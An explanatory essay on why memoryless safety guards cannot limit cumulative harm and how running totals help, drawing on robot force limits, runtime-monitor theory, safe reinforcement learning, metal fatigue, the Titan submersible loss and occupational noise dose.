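# Slow and cumulative harms that never cross a trigger threshold

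## What a reactive guard checks, and why it cannot limit a total

A reactive guard is a safety mechanism that checks only the current reading or action and intervenes when it passes a set limit, called the trigger threshold. For example, a relief valve opens when the pressure in a boiler gets too high, and a robot arm stops when it presses too hard against a worker. Reactive guards prevent many accidents, but they work poorly against harm that builds up from events that each stay under the threshold, such as a crack that grows through years of ordinary loads, or hearing loss in a workshop where no single bang was loud enough to hurt. Engineers and occupational physicians have partial remedies, most of which involve keeping some record of accumulated load or exposure. The same difficulty arises with AI agents, programs that carry out a task through a long series of small actions, and running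 budgets are one proposed remedy.

### Bumpers, force limits and stop buttons

Industrial robots have some of the plainest examples of a reactive guard. The crudest is the bumper switch, a pad that closes a circuit when the robot runs into something. The guard's only rule is to stop the robot when the switch closes. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, lists bumper switches among the contact sensors in its technical manual on robots. Contact sensors are easy to implement, but they do nothing until the robot touches an object.

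A contact-force limit is a more graded version of the same thing. Some robots work beside people without a fence, and in a mode called power and force limiting they may touch a person as long as the touch is gentle. Torque sensors in the joints feed a safety circuit that slows or stops the arm when the force gets too high. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), this is the only one of the four modes of collaborative work in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 that covers physical contact, and newer specifications keep its core practice.

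The permitted forces are based on a single collision. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German accident insurers (DGUV), ties the tolerable severity to either the pain threshold, where pressure becomes painful, or the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a minor bruise. Under OSHA's test procedure, the company that installs the robot likewise measures the force and pressure of each kind of contact and compares them with the allowable values for that part of the body. There are separate values for an arm that is free to recoil and one that the robot has pinned against a fixture. The comparison is the same for the hundredth tap on a forearm as for the first.

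An emergency stop relies on a person to sense the hazard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for these buttons, requires that a single human action start the stop, that the stop override every other function of the machine, and that it hold until someone resets it by hand. The standard also calls for a design that lets people press the button without first thinking through the consequences. This works for a hand caught in a press, but it is not much use against a hazard that never looks urgent on any particular day. The standard itself defines an emergency as a hazard that someone must urgently end or avert. The button stays latched after it is pressed, but this records only the press and nothing about earlier close calls. ISO allows the emergency stop to complement other safeguards but not to replace them.

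Reactive guards are fast because they have almost nothing to compute. The textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* calls a system "purely reactive" if it decides based only on the present, and gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heater off if the temperature is fine and on otherwise. Such a system is unusually easy to test, because the order of the readings makes no difference and a tester needs to present each one only once. It also stores no record that a power cut could erase. For a hazard that does all its damage at once, a more complex device would probably add only more ways to fail.

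### Slow hazards that get past them

OSHA's robot manual happens to touch on three slow hazards that such a guard misses, though it does not group them together.

- Damage adds up. The manual warns that a robot's operating program takes no account of cumulative failure in mechanical parts, so an arm can start to behave unexpectedly after a long run of entirely normal cycles.
- The measuring device moves. This is drift, a slow change in a sensor, clock or process that nobody decided on. If a force sensor reads a little lower every month, the guard goes on comparing a wrong number with the right limit. The usual tools against it are regular recalibration and trend tests, statistical rules that combine many readings to detect a small lasting change.
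- People move the limit. A creeping limit is a safety setting that has gone a long way by decisions that each looked acceptable. OSHA tells employers to check from time to time that, for example, a robot's speed limit has not increased, and suggests comparing checksums, short codes that change whenever anyone alters the safety settings.

In cases of drift and creeping limits, the guard works as designed, but one of the two values it compares has been corrupted. When damage accumulates, the guard can fail even with a perfect sensor and an unchanged limit.

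### Two histories with the same reading

Each event has a charge, a number of units of harm that is never negative. The running total is the stored sum of the charges so far, and the budget is the largest running total allowed over a stated period or lifetime. Suppose the budget is 100 units and an event with a charge of 9 is about to happen.

In one history the machine is new. The event would raise its total from 0 to 9, so there is no reason to refuse it. In another, eleven events of 9 have already brought the total to 99, and one more would take it to 108. The guard should therefore admit the event in the new machine and refuse it in the worn one. But a guard without memory decides only from its current input, which is 9 in both cases, so it must make the same decision. It either lets the worn machine go over budget or blocks a harmless event in the new one.

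Any rule, however elaborate, that takes only the current reading as input has the same problem as a threshold. *Intelligent Agents* makes the general point by comparing functions that map the current state of the world to an action with functions that map the whole sequence of states so far to an action. Every function of the first kind has an equivalent of the second kind, but the reverse does not generally hold. The chapter adds that a system cannot tell apart two states of the world that produce the same percept.

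If the trigger threshold is 10 and fifty events of size 9 arrive, all fifty pass without an alarm. They total 450, which is four and a half times the budget of 100.

A memoryless guard can keep the total within a budget *B* if its threshold *θ* is low enough. If up to *N* events may arrive and each may be as large as *θ*, the worst total is *Nθ*, so *θ* must be at most *B*/*N*. For fifty events and a budget of 100, that gives a threshold of 2. The guard then blocks an event of size 9 even if it is the only event the machine will ever experience. Setting the threshold this way also requires knowing *N* in advance. With five hundred events the threshold falls to 0.2, and if nobody can say how many events there will be, the only safe threshold is zero.

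A guard with no memory could admit events at random, but this would control only the average total. If it admits each event of size 9 with probability 2/9, the expected total over fifty events is exactly 100. In about 44 runs out of 100, however, it would admit twelve or more events and the total would exceed 100. In other runs, it would refuse events that the budget had plenty of room for.

A guard that stores the running total avoids this problem. Before each event, it adds the new charge to the total and admits the event only if the result is at most 100. It admits eleven events of 9, reaching 99, and stops the twelfth. It would still admit a later event of 1. It also admits a single event of 9 in an otherwise quiet life.

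It would also pass a single event of 60. If 60 units at once would break an arm, the guard needs both this check and the old trigger threshold of 10, because they limit different things.

### The total as one more reading

The improved guard still uses a threshold. It adds the new charge to the stored sum and refuses the charge if the result exceeds 100. A threshold can therefore limit a total once the total is stored as a variable. The original guard's fault seems to have been what it measured, not its use of a threshold.

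A reactive guard can limit a total if the quantity it senses already reflects that total. The float valve in a toilet cistern has no memory and responds only to the current water level, yet it reliably limits how much water collects, because the level measures that total. Two histories with different totals produce different levels, so the two-histories argument does not apply. A reactive guard cannot limit the total when its sensor reads only the inflow. For example, a force sensor used to protect a joint from wear reads the current force, not the wear accumulated so far.

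In *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, Fong (2004) ranked security monitors, programs that watch the actions of other software and decide which to allow, by the information they keep. Memoryless monitors rank lowest. They have a single internal state, so they either always allow or always refuse a given action. The highest-ranked monitors keep the full sequence of past actions. Fong proved that a monitor that distinguishes strictly more histories can enforce strictly more policies, so the gap between a guard with a running total and one without is not specific to the 100-unit example.

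Some memory is not always enough, and it can be the wrong memory. Fong paid particular attention to monitors that keep only the set of actions that have occurred, with no order and no count. That suffices for quite realistic rules. One is the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open those of a competitor. But fifty identical events of 9 form the same set as one event of 9, so a monitor of this kind could not hold our budget either. (As Fong notes, stamping each action with its position in the sequence repairs this, since no two entries are then alike.)

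A running total, by contrast, reduces the whole history to one number. Fong's condition for a legitimate summary of the past is that two histories with the same summary must still have the same summary after the same further event. Sums satisfy this condition, because adding 9 to two equal totals gives two equal totals. The total can therefore replace the full history, provided that the harm depends only on the sum. That depends on the physics or physiology of the harm, and it is not always true.

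### What a monitor with a history can enforce

Fong was building on Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which describes what this sort of guard can and cannot do. Schneider considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps as it runs and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a mechanism has access to everything the program has done so far, but not to what it will do next or what it might have done instead. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", and derived three conditions that any enforceable rule must meet.

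A limit on a running total meets all three conditions. First, an observer must be able to tell whether a run breaks the rule by looking at that run alone, and the total depends only on the charges in that run. Second, a run that has broken the rule must stay in violation whatever follows, and the total can never fall because charges are never negative. Third, every violation must be detectable after a finite number of steps, and this one is detectable at the event that takes the total past 100.

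The middle condition needs more care if the harm can heal. If rest lowers the total, "never above 100" is still a safety property, but "back under 100 by the end of the week" is not, because the run might end on Wednesday at 110. Schneider reasons that a monitor cannot count on future recovery, so it must forbid exceeding the limit even in runs that would have recovered.

Schneider's main illustration is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two internal states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It allows a send command in the first state and terminates the run in the second. This is the simplest case of the two-histories argument, because one bit of memory is enough to tell the histories apart. For longer rules, Schneider replaces the state diagram with ordinary variables that the monitor updates at each step, and a running total is such a variable. Schneider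 uses a sum of past values as the example of a record that needs ever more storage as a run goes on. A budget keeps the storage bounded because the guard refuses any charge that would take the sum past 100. With whole-number charges, the variable takes at most 101 values, which requires little memory.

Basin et al. (2012), who refined Schneider's setting, summarise the result in two parts: the sequence of actions is enough to tell whether a run complies, and nothing bad happens at any point in a compliant run. Their example of a rule that fits this description is access control based on past behaviour.

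Schneider showed that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may forbid runs that did no harm. In the worked example, lowering the threshold to 2 forbids some harmless runs, and lowering it to zero forbids everything. Schneider also showed that monitors running side by side enforce all of their rules, so an engineer can keep the trigger threshold of 10 and add a separate monitor for the running total.

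### The same move in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which action to take in each situation, reached for the same device some years ago. The standard approach at the time gave the program a safety budget but let it choose actions from the current situation alone. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, pointed out that its actions ought to depend on the safety constraint and did not. Their remedy was to add the remaining budget to the description of the situation. If *d* is the budget and *l* the safety cost of a step, the new variable *z* starts at *d*, and each step subtracts its cost:

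*z*₀ = *d*,  *z*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ − *l*ₜ

The general version also discounts later costs, but the experiments set the discount factor to one. If *z* falls below zero, the program receives an infinite penalty, or in practice a large one. Sootla and colleagues proved that the best strategy then depends on both the ordinary situation and *z*. They traced the idea to a 2005 control-theory paper by Daryin and Kurzhanski.

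In one of their experiments, on balancing a double pendulum with a budget of 40, they kept the penalty for overspending but hid the extra variable, the remaining budget, from the learner. The learner left much of the budget unused and did markedly worse at the task. This looks a lot like the memoryless guard with its threshold of 2, which has to be cautious everywhere because it cannot detect when caution is needed. Hiding the variable did little harm on a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum, because every trial began from nearly the same position and the remaining budget at any given moment was about the same in every run. Sootla and colleagues remark that it is therefore easy to overlook how useful the extra variable is.

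They also compared their method with others that kept the safety cost within budget on average. Some runs of those methods went far over the limit, the same defect as in the coin-tossing guard. Their own method kept every test run within budget on the swing-up task, but a few runs went over in a harder simulated navigation task. It also did nothing to prevent runs from going over budget during training. A follow-up paper, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), tried to reduce these overruns by adjusting the starting budget as training went on.

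Unlike Schneider's monitor, a learner that can see the remaining budget can hold some of it back. The monitor admits events in the order they arrive, so it admits eleven and refuses the twelfth, even if the twelfth was the one that mattered.

### What the remedy takes for granted

Dose accounting means adding up charges and acting on the sum. It requires a known charge for each event, a known budget, and a record of every event. I suspect most practical failures come from problems with one of these inputs rather than with the logic.

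Dose accounting means adding up the charges for individual events and acting on the total. It requires a known charge for each event, a known budget, and a record that covers every event.

The charge recorded for each event may be wrong. If a sensor reads ten per cent low, an event that uses 9 units is recorded as 8.1. The guard then admits twelve events with a recorded total of 97.2, when the true total is 108. An engineer who is unsure of the charge can set it high to be safe, but doubling it to 18 stops the machine after five events, when it has used only 45 units. Uncertainty about the charge therefore reduces useful work even when nothing goes wrong. The budget is even harder to determine. No single test can establish how many contacts a forearm tolerates over a working life, although one can establish whether a particular contact hurts. People can also change the budget a little at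 a time, as they can any other setting.

Schneider explicitly requires that the monitor's input be correct and complete, and that the program under watch have no way to alter the monitor's variables. Completeness is hard to achieve. In the rule about messages, for example, there may be many ways to send one, some of them obscure, and whoever writes the rule has to find them all. A gap is especially bad for a running total, because the guard can neither count nor refuse an event that isn't recorded. Events can continue by the unrecorded route after the guard has blocked all the others, so the true total has no limit.

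Schneider notes that designers can give each component of a system its own monitor, which adds little overhead and works well when all the relevant events happen at that component. But separate monitors don't by themselves limit a total that several components add to. If three robots each have their own counter and a budget of 100 units, each can give the same worker 11 events of 9 units, for a combined 297. To keep the combined total within 100, either the counters share one record, or each robot gets a third of the budget and stops there even on days when the other two are idle.

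A guard must also be able to stop what it counts. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This rule is a safety property, but a monitor that works by halting the program cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program halts. Rust similarly builds up with time alone. A running total can track it, but there is no event to refuse, so the only option is to take the part out of service before the total reaches its limit. Metal fatigue is an intermediate case. An operator could in principle refuse a load, but engineers mostly add up the damage, in the simplest case by Miner's rule, and retire the part.

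## Metal fatigue: adding up damage from loads that are each safe

An engineer who wants to retire a part before it breaks has to know how much of its life each load uses up. August Wöhler, a German railway engineer, was breaking axles on test machines in the 1850s to find out. Engineers eventually settled on keeping a running total of the life used, and they now know fairly well from testing where that method goes wrong.

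### How a safe load starts a crack

Fatigue is the slow cracking of a material under repeated loads it could easily carry once. A steel bar might survive a single pull of 400 megapascals (MPa, newtons of force per square millimetre) but break after a few hundred thousand pulls of 250 MPa.

Stress in a part rises around holes, corners, scratches and specks of impurity. At the edge of a round hole in a wide plate, it reaches three times the average. A few grains of metal at these spots can deform permanently while the rest of the part springs back. Inside those grains, planes of atoms slip back and forth with each load and do not quite return to where they started. The surface roughens into tiny ridges and grooves, and one of the grooves deepens into a crack.

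The crack then concentrates stress at its tip. Each load that pulls it open moves the tip forward, often by less than a thousandth of a millimetre, and unloading does not move it back. As the crack grows, each load moves the tip further. Eventually too little metal remains, and the part breaks under a load it has carried many times before. A guard with its trigger threshold just below the part's original breaking strength would have allowed every one of those loads, including the one that broke it.

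### The stress-life curve

To measure how fast this happens, a laboratory takes a batch of matching specimens and loads the first one up and down over a fixed range of stress until it breaks. It counts the cycles, then repeats the test on other specimens at other stresses. A plot of stress against cycles to failure is a stress-life curve, also called an S–N curve. On logarithmic axes, much of the curve is close to a straight line, which the American engineer Olin Basquin described in 1910:

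*N*(*S*) = *N*₀ × (*S*₀ / *S*)^*m*

Here *N*(*S*) is the number of cycles to failure at stress range *S*, *N*₀ is the known life at some reference stress *S*₀, and the exponent *m* comes from the tests. *m* is around 3 for many welded steel joints and higher for smooth machined parts. With an exponent of 5, halving the stress makes the part last 32 times as long.

For many plain steels, the line levels off somewhere between one and ten million cycles. Polished specimens do not break in an ordinary test below a certain stress, called the fatigue limit, which is often about half the tensile strength. The usual explanation is that carbon and nitrogen atoms dissolved in the iron collect around the crystal defects that allow slip and pin those defects in place, while any tiny cracks that do form stop at the next grain boundary. Aluminium alloys mostly lack this pinning, so their line keeps falling.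 Handbooks therefore give aluminium a fatigue strength at a stated number of cycles, such as 500 million, and a part may still break at that stress after more cycles.

If a steel part has a true fatigue limit, loads below it do no damage, and a reactive guard with its threshold at that limit can protect the part indefinitely without a record of past loads. Aluminium has no such limit, so someone has to track the accumulated damage. Corrosion and welding can remove steel's limit too, and in tests of about a billion cycles, cracks sometimes start from impurities inside the metal at stresses that looked safe.

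### Miner's rule

The stress-life curve gives the charge for a single cycle. If a part lasts *N* cycles at some stress, each cycle at that stress uses 1/*N* of its life. Arvid Palmgren proposed adding up these fractions for ball bearings in 1924, and Milton Miner, an engineer at Douglas Aircraft, did the same for aircraft structures in 1945. Under what engineers now call Miner's rule, a part fails when

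*n*₁/*N*₁ + *n*₂/*N*₂ + *n*₃/*N*₃ + … = 1

where each *n* is the number of cycles the part has actually had at one stress and each *N* is the number it could have taken at that stress alone. This is dose accounting with a budget of 1. The charges are never negative, because a crack in metal does not heal (bone and tendon fatigue too, but living tissue repairs itself).

Take a part with an exponent of 5 that lasts 1,000,000 cycles at 100 MPa. Basquin's law gives its life as 1,000,000 × (100/80)⁵, or about 3.05 million cycles, at 80 MPa and about 402,000 cycles at 120 MPa. Suppose the part has had the following history.

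| Stress range | Cycles so far | Cycles to failure | Share of life used | Share used if 10% weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MPa | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 80 MPa | 600,000 | 3,052,000 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 120 MPa | 100,000 | 402,000 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Total | 900,000 | | 0.65 | 1.09 |

The part has used about 65% of its life and could withstand roughly another 355,000 cycles at 100 MPa. The 120 MPa loads make up a ninth of the cycles but do more damage than either of the other groups.

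The last column shows how sensitive the answer is to the part's strength. If the part is 10% weaker than its drawings, so that it lasts a million cycles at 90 MPa instead of 100 MPa, the calculated damage from each load rises by a factor of 1/0.9⁵, or 69%. The part that seemed to have a third of its life left should already have broken. The fifth power also magnifies errors in the measured load. If a strain gauge reads 10% low, the calculation leaves out 41% of the fatigue damage.

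### Turning a real load record into cycles

Applying Miner's rule requires counting stress cycles, which is easy in laboratory tests with regular loads but harder on a wing or a bridge, where the load varies irregularly. Suppose the stress climbs from 0 to 60 MPa, dips to 40, climbs to 100 and drops back to 0. The metal has gone from 0 to 100 and back, with a small dip on the way up, and that full cycle does most of the harm. The obvious counting method, which treats every rise and every fall as half a cycle, gives four half-cycles with ranges of 60, 20, 60 and 100, so it counts the full cycle as only half a cycle.

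Rainflow counting, which Tatsuo Endo and colleagues introduced in Japan in 1968, deals with this. It first reduces the record to its turning points, here 0, 60, 40, 100 and 0. It then looks at four turning points in a row. If the middle swing is no larger than the swings on either side of it, the method counts that swing as one complete cycle, deletes its two points and joins up what remains. In the example, it removes the dip from 60 to 40 as a cycle of range 20. That leaves 0, 100 and 0, one cycle of range 100. (The name comes from an image of rain running down the roofs of a pagoda.)

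With an exponent of 5, the obvious method gives only about 58% of the damage that rainflow counting does. The difference has a physical basis, because metal returns to its earlier stress-strain path after a small dip, and the large cycle continues as if the dip had not happened.

A computer can do this counting while the machine runs. It needs to store the turning points it has not yet paired, a table of cycle counts and the running total.

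### Where the sum goes wrong

Miner's rule leaves out the order of the loads, which affects when a part breaks. Suppose that under high loads the depth of a crack, as a share of the depth at which the part breaks, grows as the square of the fraction of life used. Under low loads it grows as the fourth power, because low loads take longer to start a crack. These powers are made up, but the pattern is realistic for smooth specimens.

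If a part spends half its high-load life first, its crack reaches a depth of 0.25. Low loads alone would take 71% of the low-load life to reach that depth, so 29% remains, and the part breaks at a Miner sum of 0.79. If the low loads come first, half of the low-load life produces a depth of only 0.06. High loads alone would reach that depth in 25% of the high-load life, so 75% remains, and the part breaks at a sum of 1.25.

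The harm depends on more than the sum. Halfway through, both of these parts have a sum of 0.5, but another 40% of a low-load life would break the first and not the second. The sum can also miss damage from loads below the fatigue limit. Such a load adds nothing to the sum on a fresh part, but once a few heavy loads have opened a crack, the same load can make it grow.

In a part that already has a crack, one heavy pull can slow the crack's growth for thousands of cycles. The pull stretches the metal ahead of the tip, which then squeezes the crack shut. Because heavy loads don't always make matters worse, adding up the damage from each load can give a total that is too high or too low. Engineers therefore can't rely on a margin alone to correct the estimate.

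Matching specimens at the same stress can also differ severalfold in life. Textbooks commonly quote Miner sums at failure from about 0.7 to 2.2, and some tests under irregular loads fall well below that range. Engineers therefore use a pessimistic stress-life curve and set the allowable Miner sum well under 1.

*Lloyd's Register*, an International Institute of Marine Surveying summary of a case study on offshore wind turbines, contains a typical budget of this sort. Designers plan for 25 years of service and apply a safety factor of three, so each joint must have a calculated life of at least 75 years. Miner's sum may therefore reach only a third by the end of service. One critical joint in the foundation had a calculated life of 52 years, which puts its sum at 0.48 after 25 years. That exceeds the budget but is still less than half the sum at which the joint should fail. The engineers planned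 risk-based inspections, using a stress-life model and a crack-growth model, instead of redesigning the joint.

### Assuming that the crack is already there

Those inspections come from a different approach, which became standard in military aviation after an American F-111 with only a little over 100 flight hours lost a wing in 1969. Its wing fitting had an undetected forging flaw, and no stress-life curve for sound metal could have predicted the failure. Since then, engineers who design aircraft for damage tolerance have assumed that a new aircraft already has a crack just small enough for the factory inspection to miss, and have calculated how fast it will grow.

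For the calculation they mostly use Paris's law, from the 1960s:

d*a*/d*N* = *C* × (Δ*K*)^*p*

The left side is how much the crack grows in one cycle. Δ*K* measures how strongly the load acts on the crack tip and is proportional to the stress range times the square root of the crack length *a*. *C* and *p* come from tests, and *p* is often between 2 and 4 for metals.

With an exponent of 4, growth per cycle is proportional to the square of the crack's length. Suppose a crack takes 100,000 cycles to grow from 1 mm to 20 mm, and the part breaks at 20 mm. The crack reaches 2 mm after about 53,000 cycles. If inspectors can reliably find cracks of 2 mm, they have the remaining 47,000 cycles to find this one, and an inspection every 23,000 cycles gives them two chances.

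This avoids much of the trouble with Miner's rule, because the length of the crack reflects the damage regardless of the order of the loads. As with the water level in the cistern, a fixed limit on the crack's length is enough, provided that somebody inspects the right place early and often enough. That did not happen with the engine mount of the MD-11 freighter that crashed in 2025. The method also requires a material in which cracks grow slowly and detectably, and an owner who has measured how they grow.

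### The Titan

OceanGate, an American company, had neither for the *Titan*, a submersible that took paying customers down to the wreck of the *Titanic*. On 18 June 2023 the *Titan* imploded during a descent, killing all five people on board. The fullest accounts are *Submersible implosion and loss of life* (2026), by the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, and *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

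The pressure hull was a cylinder of carbon fibre and epoxy, 12.7 cm thick, with a titanium dome at each end. Only the ends were metal, but the hull had the same problem as an axle, because every dive loaded it and every return to the surface unloaded it. It had already been down to about 3,840 m thirteen times. On its last dive it failed at about 3,360 m. A check on depth alone, with a limit based on what the hull had already survived, would have allowed that dive.

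OceanGate had reason to worry about repeated dives, because it had retired an earlier carbon-fibre hull in 2019 after finding cracks and separated layers. For the replacement it built two one-third scale models, which did badly in pressure tests because the fibres had wrinkled. It then switched to curing the cylinder as five layers bonded one on top of another, and built the full-size hull without testing a model made that way. That hull passed four pressure tests in early 2021. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, normal practice for a new material would be hundreds or possibly thousands of test cycles on full-scale models.

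A contractor analysing the stresses in OceanGate's new hull asked the company about fatigue modelling. OceanGate answered that its acoustic monitoring system would detect damage in real time, and that it had demonstrated this on the previous hull. In effect, it proposed to rely on an alarm instead of keeping a running total of the damage.

### An alarm that started again from zero

Carbon fibres make a noise when they break, and the hull had eight acoustic sensors to detect it. The system counted any sound above a set amplitude as a "hit", and the pilot's screen showed green, yellow or red depending on the number of hits so far. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada could not establish the exact settings, and reports only that yellow came between 30 and 50 hits. A former director of engineering told the NTSB that yellow came at 30 and red at 50, and that red meant aborting the dive.

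The alarm kept a running total, but over the wrong period, because OceanGate reset the count after every dive. With a yellow level of 30, the hull could have produced 29 hits on each of its thirteen trips to full depth, 377 in all, and the screen would have stayed green. The system was also off between dives, so it recorded nothing during towing, lifting, road transport or storage.

OceanGate's checklist for whole missions also used thresholds. Small deviations, such as a late diver, counted as anomalies. More than fifteen anomalies made a "strike", and three strikes cancelled the dive. This is a sensible way to catch a day when many things go wrong, but it doesn't detect a hull that gets slightly worse with each dive.

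Even if OceanGate had kept the count from one dive to the next, it would have had no basis for setting a lifetime limit, because it had never tested a hull of this construction to destruction. It took its alarm levels from the cracked first hull and the scale models, which it had made by different methods. The count was probably also too low. According to the NTSB's *Materials Investigation of the Experimental OceanGate Submersible Titan* (2024), three of the eight sensors did not appear to detect acoustic events. A dead sensor gave the same reading as a working sensor on a quiet hull, and nobody could reach the sensors without taking the submersible apart.

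Even if the system had counted perfectly, its warning might have come too late. Surfacing from the depth of the *Titanic* and getting everyone out could take three and a half hours, and nobody knew how long before a failure the red warning would appear. The system had no audible alarm, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found no guidance on what to do at yellow. The board adds that the system could not necessarily detect gradual, small-scale failures, which were the main concern in a hull under repeated load.

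### The change after dive 80

The second system was closer to crack inspection. Strain gauges glued to the hull measured how much it deformed as the pressure rose. In a sound hull, strain rises with depth along the same straight line on every dive. A change in that line is a sign that the structure has changed. OceanGate planned to download and study these data after each dive.

On 15 July 2022, as the *Titan* was coming up from dive 80, the people inside and the crew of a small boat on the surface heard a loud bang. The instruments recorded a burst of acoustic activity and a sudden jump in some of the strain readings, but no alarm level tripped. Staff and customers were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. The chief executive looked at the data and, according to the NTSB, told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

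The *Titan* made three more deep dives that month, numbers 81 to 83. On all three, the strain near the surface no longer changed linearly with depth. The NTSB found this change at several gauge positions but not at others. OceanGate did not notice it. The company had plotted strain against time, next to a plot of depth, which made dives hard to compare. The NTSB used the standard method of plotting strain directly against depth, which showed the change clearly.

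The Transportation Safety Board of Canada quantified a similar change at a gauge on the top centre of the cylinder by comparing the slope of the strain line near the surface with the slope over the whole dive.

| Depth range | Excess slope, 5 August 2021 | Excess slope, 19 July 2022 (dive 81) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 300 m | 21% | 98% |
| 300 to 600 m | 8.5% | 29% |

Over the full descent to 3,840 m, the two dives looked nearly identical. The likely explanation is that layers of the hull had separated and carried the load independently in shallow water, but deeper down the pressure squeezed them together until they behaved like a sound wall again. Anyone who checked the strain only at the bottom, where the stress was greatest, would have found nothing wrong.

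The NTSB concluded that the hull probably suffered one or more separations between its bonded layers at the end of dive 80, and that OceanGate should have taken it out of service at once. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada would not say whether the bang caused the change, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards. Its comparison also starts from a dive eleven months earlier, so it cannot show when the change happened. The NTSB's dive-by-dive comparison is better evidence of the timing, since the lines are straight up to dive 80 and bent from dive 81.

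Unlike the hit counter, the strain gauges measured an effect of the accumulated damage, but they had no threshold and, as the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found, there was no set response to odd readings. Choosing a threshold would have been hard because the scale models' strain lines had bent at varying depths and for varying times before the models failed. With so little known, the safe rule would have been to stop diving at the first lasting change in the readings.

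### Dive 88

After the 2022 season the *Titan* sat outdoors in St. John's, Newfoundland, into the following February. Any water in the hull could have frozen and forced the layers further apart. In 2023 OceanGate stopped carrying the submersible on a ship's deck and instead towed it about 2,900 nautical miles on a floating platform. The NTSB concluded that something in this period did further damage but could not determine what. A study for the Canadian investigation found that towing alone should not have harmed a sound hull, though it did not consider one that was already damaged.

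The next four dives went no deeper than about 10 m, so they gave no useful strain readings. Dive 88 was the first deep dive in almost eleven months. At 10:47 a.m., about 500 m above the seabed, the crew sent a message that they had dropped two weights. This was earlier than usual, which suggests that they were trying to slow the descent, but nobody knows why. The hull failed about five seconds later. The implosion destroyed the computer that held the dive's acoustic and strain data, so nobody knows what the pilot's screen showed either.

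The NTSB attributes the failure to local buckling, in which part of the wall bends out of shape and gives way. Separated layers make this much more likely. The bending stiffness of a plate is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so two loose halves together have only a quarter of the stiffness of the bonded whole. OceanGate had already seen how little warning buckling gives. In December 2015, a carbon-fibre dome on an early scale model failed in a pressure test without any sign from the strain gauges, and the failure was attributed at the time to buckling.

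### How much life had the hull used?

After the accident, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada calculated, as OceanGate had not, how much of the hull's fatigue life had been used before the last dive. It counted 24 significant loadings, including the pressure tests but excluding dives shallower than 70 m. For a defect-free cylinder with the properties in the fibre manufacturer's specification, these loadings would have used less than 0.00001% of the fatigue life. The board then repeated the calculation with strengths that the NTSB had measured on a piece trimmed from the end of the real cylinder. Based on the strongest sample, the hull should have survived, but based on the weakest, the loadings could have used more than 82% of its fatigue life.

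The load history was the same each time, but the answers differ by a factor of more than eight million. The last column of the worked example shows the same effect on a much smaller scale. With an exponent of 5, one hull would have to be about 24 times as strong as the other to produce that difference, which is not credible. But carbon-fibre composites generally have much flatter stress-life curves than metals, and so much higher exponents. With an exponent of 25, one hull would need to be only 1.9 times as strong. For a material like this, a careful count of dives is of very little use without tests of the actual hull.

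The result fits the board's view that the cylinder probably failed progressively, with damage building up on each dive, but does not prove it. Even the worst case totals 0.82, and Miner's rule predicts failure at 1. The samples also came from one end of the cylinder and may not represent the rest. The NTSB found no further change in the strain response across dives 81, 82 and 83, which looks more like damage in a few sudden jumps than steady wear. A running total based on dives alone would not have included a jump caused by ice or a rough tow.

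It could still have grounded the hull in time. With the wind turbine's safety factor of three, the limit would have been 33% of the calculated life. On the weakest sample's figures, the *Titan* passed that limit before the end of the 2022 season, since it made no more deep dives until its last one. OceanGate would have needed to know how weak its material was, and its contractor had recommended tests to find out. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada reviewed the documents and concluded that nobody had done the tests.

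## Dose limits for the body: noise, repeated impacts and ergonomic strain

Researchers know far more about how much noise an ear can tolerate than OceanGate knew about the limits of its hull, because decades of hearing tests on factory workers have linked exposure to hearing loss. Since 1969, US law has limited noise by adding up workers' exposure, at first only for federal contractors. Limits on repeated blows to the head, and on the strain of lifting and gripping, are newer and rest on weaker evidence. Living tissue also repairs itself, which makes cumulative damage harder to calculate than it is for metal.

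### The daily noise dose

Loud noise damages the hair cells of the inner ear, which turn vibration into nerve signals and do not grow back. Sound becomes painful at around 140 decibels, but years of work at 90 can ruin a person's hearing without any pain to warn them.

Instead, the worker wears a noise dosimeter, a small meter with a microphone near the ear. It samples the sound level many times a second and keeps the running total. Levels are in dBA, decibels adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches. OSHA's *Noise Exposure Computation*, a mandatory appendix to the federal noise standard, gives the formula for the dose *D* in per cent:

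*D* = 100 × (*C*₁/*T*₁ + *C*₂/*T*₂ + *C*₃/*T*₃ + …)

Each *C* is the time the worker spent at one sound level, and each *T* is the time allowed at that level. This is Miner's rule with hours in place of load cycles, and the daily limit is 100%.

The two main American rules differ in how they set *T*. NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, allows eight hours at 85 dBA and halves the time for every 3 dB above that. OSHA allows eight hours at 90 dBA and halves the time for every 5 dB. The number of decibels that halves the allowed time is called the exchange rate. For a sound level *L*, the allowed hours are:

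NIOSH: *T* = 8 / 2^((*L* − 85)/3)

OSHA: *T* = 8 / 2^((*L* − 90)/5)

Suppose a worker spends four hours at 85 dBA, two hours at 88 and half an hour at 94.

| Level | Time spent | Time allowed (85 dBA, 3 dB) | Share of budget | Time allowed (90 dBA, 5 dB) | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 dBA | 4 h | 8 h | 50% | 16 h | 25% |
| 88 dBA | 2 h | 4 h | 50% | 10.6 h | 19% |
| 94 dBA | 0.5 h | 1 h | 50% | 4.6 h | 11% |
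| Total | 6.5 h | | 150% | | 55% |

The worker's noise dose is one and a half times the NIOSH limit but only a little over half the OSHA limit. The gap is due partly to NIOSH's stricter starting level and partly to the difference in exchange rates.

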